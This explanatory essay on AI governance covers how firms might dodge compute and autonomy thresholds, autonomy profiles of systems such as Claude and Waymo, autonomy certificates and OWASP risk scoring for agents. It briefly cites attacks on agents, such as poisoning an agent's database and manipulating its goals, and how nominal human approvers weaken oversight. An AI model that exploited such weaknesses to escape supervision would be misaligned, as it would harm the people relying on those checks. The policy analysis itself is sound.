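No published study seems to have measured bunching at a compute or autonomy threshold for AI, perhaps partly because there are too few models. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), only around 20 models appeared to exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations at the time.

Avoidance is hard to detect when few models are near the threshold. Suppose six models would normally fall between half the threshold and the threshold, and developers keep three more just below it to avoid the duties. A researcher would count nine, but when the expected number is six, chance alone produces nine or more about 15% of the time. Detection should become easier as the numbers grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Even then, outsiders often have to estimate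 a model's training compute, and a twofold error could put the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* argues that developers could use techniques that make a model more capable while saving training compute. For instance, letting a model reason for longer before it answers can improve its results without adding to its training compute. A developer that stayed at 9 × 10²⁴ operations this way would really have used less compute, but its model would not necessarily be less dangerous. It would also be hard to prove that the developer was avoiding the law, since it would have a financial reason to save compute anyway.

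Bunching at an autonomy threshold would be even harder to measure, because ordinal levels don't allow a system to be just below the line. If strict duties begin at A.4 and most agents are at A.3, their developers may be avoiding the duties, or customers may prefer agents that consult them on critical decisions. Six levels are too few to fit a convincing curve for how many agents would be at A.3 without the law.

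A better method would compare changes over time in two groups, as the bank study did. Researchers could take agents sold both in a country with the law and in one without it, then see whether approval steps spread faster in the country with the law. They could also use finer measures, such as the share of actions that need approval and the time people spend on each approval.

### When an approver changes only the label

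Suppose an agent at A.4 makes 10,000 payments, of which 100 are wrong. Strict duties would halve the wrong payments that go through, but the firm can avoid these duties by adding a person who approves each payment. A careful approver would catch 80% of the mistakes, while one who clicks through a long queue would catch 2%.

| What the firm does | Do strict duties apply? | Wrong payments that go through |
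|---|---|---|
| Keeps the agent at A.4 and complies | Yes | 50 |
| Adds a careful approver | No | 20 |
| Adds a nominal approver | No | 98 |

Both kinds of approver move the agent below A.4, so a count of agents at each level can't distinguish them. A careful approver makes the agent safer than the legal duties would, but a nominal one leaves it almost as dangerous as before, and the firm no longer has to perform the duties that would have prevented half of the mistakes.

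The same problem affects driving automation. A company could keep a car at level 2 by telling the driver to watch the road, without changing the software that drives it. The instruction makes the car safer only if the driver follows it.

To tell careful approvers from nominal ones, a regulator could hide 50 payments it knows are wrong in the approver's queue. The careful approver would catch about 40 and the nominal one about one. This is more informative than the rate at which people overrule the agent, which can be low because the agent makes few mistakes or because approvers don't check its work. But someone has to make the false payments realistic, stop them from going through and keep approvers from learning to recognise them. The test would also be hard to run where a wrong action has immediate physical effects, as with the power-grid controller.

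### Making avoidance harder

Using several criteria makes avoidance harder only if meeting any one of them triggers the duties. For example, a law could cover agents that can make a payment of more than £10,000 without approval or pay out more than £100,000 a month. A firm that split one large payment into several small ones would avoid the first limit but might still exceed the second. If the law covered only agents that exceeded both limits, a firm could avoid the duties by staying under either one.

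Averaging the criteria gives firms a different way to avoid the duties. If duties began at an average of 3, the developer of the office assistant (3,3,3,3) could lower its generality to 2 by removing a few kinds of task. The average would fall to 2.75, and the assistant would be exempt even though it would have the same power to make payments. The drawback of joining the criteria with "or" instead is that the law covers more harmless agents, so this rule works better if developers can show that their agent is an exception.

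**Averages over time** make brief reductions much less useful. If the bank in the earlier example cut its derivatives by 7% for only 15 days, its average for the year would fall by about 0.3%. To get the full benefit, it would have to keep them 7% lower all year. Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee consultative document G-SIBs revised assessment framework* (2024) reports that the Committee saw this as an advantage of daily averages.

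Separate bank rules on leverage (how much a bank borrows relative to its capital) provide some evidence that averaging works. Banks in the EU could calculate leverage from their positions at the end of each quarter, while other jurisdictions required daily averages. Research that Naylor and colleagues cite found that EU banks withdrew from the repo market at quarter-end significantly more than the others did. Daily averages require more reporting, however, and for AI agents they would require a log of when people were supervising.

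An average is also the wrong measure when harm can happen quickly. A grid controller that runs unsupervised for one day a year is unsupervised less than 0.3% of the time, but it could black out a region on that day. For such systems, the law should use the highest level of autonomy reached during the year.

**Anti-avoidance clauses** let a regulator ignore arrangements that exist mainly to escape a duty. A general clause can catch tricks the legislature didn't foresee, but it is a standard, so it has the costs Kaplow describes. The regulator would have to prove why a firm made a change, and a firm with a good reason to limit its agent might worry that the regulator would treat the limit as avoidance.

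A narrower clause avoids the question of motive. It could add up the spending limits of all agents that serve the same firm for the same purpose, much as the European Commission's draft guidelines would treat linked agents as a single system. Two agents with limits of £9,000 each would then count as one with a limit of £18,000. This rule can be unfair to firms that separate their agents so that an attacker who hijacks one can't use another's login. Such a firm should be able to keep the lower classification if it shows that the separation works.

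Graduated duties reduce the reward for staying below any one line. Instead of imposing the full £100,000 of duties above £10,000, the law could add £20,000 of duties as the limit passes each of £10,000, £11,000, £12,000, £13,000 and £14,000. A firm that needs a limit of £12,500 would then choose £12,000 rather than £10,000. No firm would lower its limit by more than £800, compared with up to £4,000 under the single threshold.

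Graduated duties weaken firms' incentive to lower an agent's spending limit, whether the reduction is real or fake. A single threshold works better if the legislature wants as few agents as possible to spend more than £10,000 without approval and inspectors can check the limits reliably. Graduated duties make more sense when firms can easily fake a reduction. Some duties, such as an outside audit, are hard to divide, so the law could instead add whole duties one at a time as the limit rises, requiring logs above £10,000, tests of the approver above £12,000 and the audit above £14,000. Each duty would need to cost little enough that firms have no strong reason to avoid it.

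## Publishing the whole profile

A firm can lower the average by limiting whichever dimension costs it least, and someone who sees only the average won't know which one it limited. Publishing the level of each dimension would reveal this. Publishing the levels is easy, but readers then have to work out what they mean for their own decisions.

### Four real systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile four systems: AlphaGo, the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control, and Waymo's self-driving car. They give no totals, so the last column below is only for comparison.

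| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without oversight, but people start and end the games and deal with technical problems. ChatGPT-3.5 needs a person to set each task and check the answer, and it affects the world only through its readers. It can respond to complicated requests but can't break the hardest ones into subtasks and reason through them.

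Claude can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision, coordinate several objectives and operate other software. Waymo's car drives itself, although staff can monitor it remotely and it may ask for help in unusual cases. The car has to balance safety, speed and comfort, and its effects on passengers and other vehicles are hard to reverse. Its generality is only 2 because all its tasks are part of driving.

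Claude and Waymo are only one point apart in total, but different rules would suit them. Waymo is higher on autonomy and efficacy, which calls for closer monitoring and stronger safety measures, while Claude is higher on generality, so rules for a single sector wouldn't cover it. The total also doesn't show why Claude is three points above ChatGPT-3.5. Claude scores higher on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and the two models have the same generality score.

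The 1,296 possible profiles have only 21 different totals, and 146 of them share ChatGPT-3.5's total of 10. One of these is (4,4,1,1), which could describe a factory robot that repeats a single task almost unsupervised.

Because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain each level, readers can also challenge it. They rate AlphaGo's efficacy at 1 because it can't change the rules of Go. Yet they credit it with complete mastery of the game, and their grid assigns a 3 to comprehensive control of a simulated environment. Claude's efficacy of 3 is more open to question because the grid has no obvious place for software that acts directly on other software. An agent that instructs a bank's payment system neither works through people nor handles physical objects, but it could move millions of pounds.

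In 2026, The Living Library posted the abstract of a newer version of the paper, which keeps the four dimensions and makes a stronger claim for the profiles. The 2025 abstract offered readers "the opportunity to develop governance approaches". The new one presents the profiles themselves as "guidance for effective AI governance", but it gives no rule for getting from a profile to a decision.

### Indexes, system cards and certificates

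*System cards* are reports that AI developers publish about their tests of a new model. They usually give a separate result for each danger, so a reader can see a worrying result on cyberattacks next to a reassuring one on honesty. But the developer chooses the tests, and a model's card can't cover every agent that customers later build by connecting the model to their email or bank accounts.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records the same fields for many agents, which makes the agents easier to compare and shows how much information is missing. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 64% of the safety-related fields are empty for browser agents, compared with 63% for enterprise agents and 43% for chat agents. Browser agents, which click, scroll and fill in forms on the open web, also operate at the highest levels of autonomy,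 with the least human supervision.

In theory, firms have a reason to fill these gaps. Suppose agents score from 1 (safest) to 5 on a safety test, with equal numbers at each score, and buyers assume that an unpublished result is average. Firms with a 1 or a 2 gain by publishing. The unpublished scores then average 4, so firms with a 3 gain by publishing too, and eventually only those with a 5 don't publish. The empty fields suggest this pressure is weak, perhaps because buyers don't notice what is missing or because some firms never ran the tests. A regulator could strengthen it by treating every empty field as the worst level.

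An outside body could also check what firms disclose. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, digital documents that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer submits the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent does not exceed a certain level. A third party, such as a government institute or a non-profit, runs private tests and issues the certificate if the agent passes. Other developers and agents can read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

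Feng and colleagues suggest setting an agent's level by how much help it needs to reach a pass mark on a test. In the first round the agent works alone, and if it passes, it is at level 5, the highest. If it fails, a user approves or rejects its actions in the next round, as at level 4, and helps more in each later round until it passes.

This test measures ability as well as autonomy, although Feng and colleagues want to separate the two. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks alone and 85% with a user's approvals. It is at level 4 if the pass mark is 80% and level 5 if the pass mark is 60%. If two agents never consult anyone, the one that often fails would get a lower level than the competent one. Testers could measure the design more directly by checking whether the agent stops and waits when nobody answers its request for approval.

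Agents with different certified levels may also pose similar risks. In an example from Feng and colleagues, one agent can earn money by itself, and another can do so once a user clicks "approve". The first has the higher level, but the risks are similar.

### A score with its ratings attached

Security teams can use both a score and a profile. A CVSS score for a software flaw can come with a *vector string*, a line of abbreviated ratings such as "AV:N" (an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet) and "PR:N" (the attacker needs no account). Two of OWASP's worked examples show why the string is useful.

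| Rating | Agent that misuses its tools | Agent that directs other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can be | Anywhere on the internet | On the internal network |
| Account needed | None | A low-level one |
| Does a user have to take part? | Yes | No |
| Damage to the agent's own system | High | High |
| Damage to connected systems | High | High |
| CVSS score | 9.4 | 9.4 |

A firm can't use the score alone to decide which flaw to fix first. One that keeps outsiders off its internal network could reasonably start with the first flaw, while one that worries more about its own employees might start with the second.

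OWASP is less consistent about its own score for agents. It tells assessors to report a single number and makes the breakdown optional, but its template for machine-readable reports requires the CVSS string and all ten factor ratings.

The template is the better policy because cases with the same total can need different remedies. In one example, an attacker uses a deepfake to extort money from a chief executive. In another, a disgruntled employee poisons the database that an agent relies on. Both have a factor total of 7.5, but the deepfake agent scores 0 for long-term memory and 1 for changing identity, while the other agent scores the reverse. Limiting what the agent remembers could help in the second case but would do nothing in the first.

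The full ratings also let readers redo the calculation with values they prefer. If a partial rating counts as 0.2 rather than 0.5, the database example's score falls from 8.9 to 8.5, which is still High.

### Someone still has to decide

The main objection to publishing profiles without a total is that readers will make up their own. A safety team with ten profiles and time for three reviews has to rank them. If each member weighs the levels privately, nobody can criticise the weights.

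Private weighing is worrying because the evidence Dawes collected suggests that people are better at rating separate factors than at combining them. It also leads to inconsistent decisions. Suppose each official in an agency would put a certain kind of borderline system under strict duties 70% of the time. Two officials deciding independently would disagree about 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of such systems, so a developer's duties would depend partly on which official handled the case.

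A published total avoids this inconsistency by fixing the weights for everyone. But whoever sets the weights can't know each reader's circumstances, such as whether a firm's internal network is open to outsiders. A score also doesn't replace judgment. OWASP recommends that a committee of security, privacy and engineering staff classify each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk, using both the score and "qualitative judgment".

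How much readers need a total depends on how much time they have and whether they can compensate for a bad result later. Some food labels give a product one grade, while others rate its fat, sugar and salt separately. A single grade that lets good and bad points offset each other makes some sense for a shopper, who has a few seconds and can make up for a salty soup by eating less salt at dinner. Someone approving the power-grid controller (5,5,1,1) may have weeks to study the profile, and nothing the controller does later will make up for a blackout.

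Readers with that much time can answer most of the objection by writing down a rule before they see the profiles. Others can then criticize the rule as easily as a set of weights, and the rule doesn't have to produce a total.

### Rules that use the levels directly

The simplest rule relies on dominance. If a regulator has approved the office assistant at (3,3,3,3), it can also approve a version at (2,3,3,3) without another review. The approval would carry over to all 255 other profiles that are no higher on any dimension. A refusal would carry over to the 80 other profiles that are at least as high on every dimension. Either way, the remaining 960 would need a new decision. This rule assumes that a higher level never lowers the risk, which is doubtful for goal complexity.

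A buyer can instead set a condition for each dimension. A bank that wants a general assistant might require a generality of at least 3, with autonomy and efficacy no higher than 3. Of the four published systems, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet pass. AlphaGo fails on generality, and Waymo fails all three conditions. Like dominance, this method needs no common unit. But the bank has to reject a system that misses one condition by a single level, however good it is otherwise. It also still has to choose between the two systems that passed.

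A *decision tree* can take account of combinations. It is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. OWASP is working with industry and academic partners on decision trees for flaws in agents, based on a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Under SSVC, different organisations can use different trees. OWASP intends the trees to complement its score by turning severity bands into decisions that suit each organisation. If a tree starts from the severity band, though, any mistake in the score carries over into the decision.

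A tree can also start from the profile itself. This small one is enough for the three invented systems:

1. Is efficacy 4 or 5? If not, go to question 3.
2. Is autonomy 4 or 5? If so, the operator must install an override and have an outside expert test it before use. If not, a second person must confirm dangerous commands. Stop here in either case.
3. Are goal complexity and generality both 4 or 5? If so, experts must test the system for dangerous advice. Stop here. If not, go to question 4.
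4. Is autonomy 3 or more? If so, the firm must keep logs and require approval for actions that can't be undone. If not, there are no extra duties.

The answer to the first two questions is "yes" for the controller, so its operator has to install and test an override. The research adviser (1,1,5,5) skips to question 3 and has to be tested for dangerous advice. The office assistant goes on to question 4, which requires logs and approvals. All three systems average 3, but each gets duties that fit the harm it could do, and nobody has to decide whether the controller is riskier than the adviser.

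Trying the tree on other systems reveals two mistakes. AlphaGo has an autonomy of 3, so question 4 would require logs and approvals for playing Go. Adding a minimum efficacy of 2 to that question would exempt AlphaGo. The second mistake is more serious. A system at (5,5,5,5) would stop at question 2 and never be tested for dangerous advice. The regulator could fix this by asking question 3 about every system.

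The tree still contains value judgments, including the cut-offs at 4. Some firms would try to stay just below those cut-offs. But the tree has only a few questions, so critics can test it on a list of systems before it becomes law.

### Which profile to publish

A profile describes a system in a particular configuration, so a firm has to choose which configurations to report. An agent with five optional tools and two approval settings has 2⁵ × 2 = 64 configurations, and publishing a profile for each would overwhelm most readers.

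Publishing only the highest level on each dimension is shorter but can describe a system that doesn't exist. Suppose customers can let an agent read files without supervision, which puts autonomy at 5 and efficacy at 0. They can also let it control machinery if a person approves every action, which puts autonomy at 1 and efficacy at 4. The published levels would be 5 for autonomy and 4 for efficacy, which describe an agent that controls machinery without supervision, though neither setting allows this. A better summary would list the few configurations that lead to different duties.

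The firm also has to decide whether to rate what the agent could do or what it has permission to do. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* sorts agents into three levels by how far their design lets them change their own organisation. An agent that can run code and rewrite its own configuration is at level 3, even if its permissions and behaviour stay at level 1. The paper rates the design because nobody can guarantee that permissions and monitoring will keep working. Feng and colleagues' levels, by contrast, take required approvals into account.

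A profile could give both ratings, since both are useful. A customer who wants to know how the agent will normally behave needs the permitted level, while a security team planning for what happens if the controls fail needs to know what the design makes possible.

Even a good profile goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend regular reviews of each deployment, because new tools, memory or reasoning abilities can raise several levels at once. They also argue that efficacy rises sharply when a firm adds an agent to a service with hundreds of millions of users, so a level can change even if the software stays the same. Feng and colleagues' scheme requires developers to renew an agent's certificate whenever its tools or environment change, though small updates could get a faster review. OWASP lists new kinds of attack as another reason to reassess, and warns that combinations of agents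 and tools can create risks that separate assessments miss.

### When raters disagree

Raters can disagree even about a system that stays the same. *Agentic LLM-based robotic systems for real-world applications* rates robot systems as high, moderate or low on autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, adaptability and decision-making. It rates VADER as moderate on autonomy because the robot works until it gets stuck and then asks a person or another robot for help. But on Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent that involves its user only when it can't continue alone is at level 4 out of 5.

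The review also rates VADER's adaptability as low, on the grounds that the robot adapts to unexpected obstacles by getting outside help. The same description could easily justify a higher rating. Readers can notice this only because the review prints its reasons next to the ratings.

OWASP's document contains an even larger disagreement. It lists ten risks in what it calls descending order of severity, based on expert assessment, and puts manipulation of an agent's goals last. This risk also has the lowest score in the worked examples, 7.1. Yet when OWASP surveyed its contributors in December 2025, they ranked it among the three most severe. The survey asked about whole categories of risk, while each score describes a single scenario, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But a reader who saw only the score wouldn't know that many experts take the risk more seriously.

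Raters are less likely to agree on a whole profile than on a single level. If two raters agree on each of four dimensions 80% of the time, independently, they produce the same profile only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. Their totals would agree more often, partly because opposite differences cancel out. One rater might put an agent at (2,4,3,3) and another at (4,2,3,3), and both profiles total 12. But the first rater thinks the agent is closely supervised and can do a lot of damage, while the second thinks it is loosely supervised and can do little. Under the small tree above, the first rating would require a second person to confirm dangerous commands, while the second would require logs and approval for irreversible actions.
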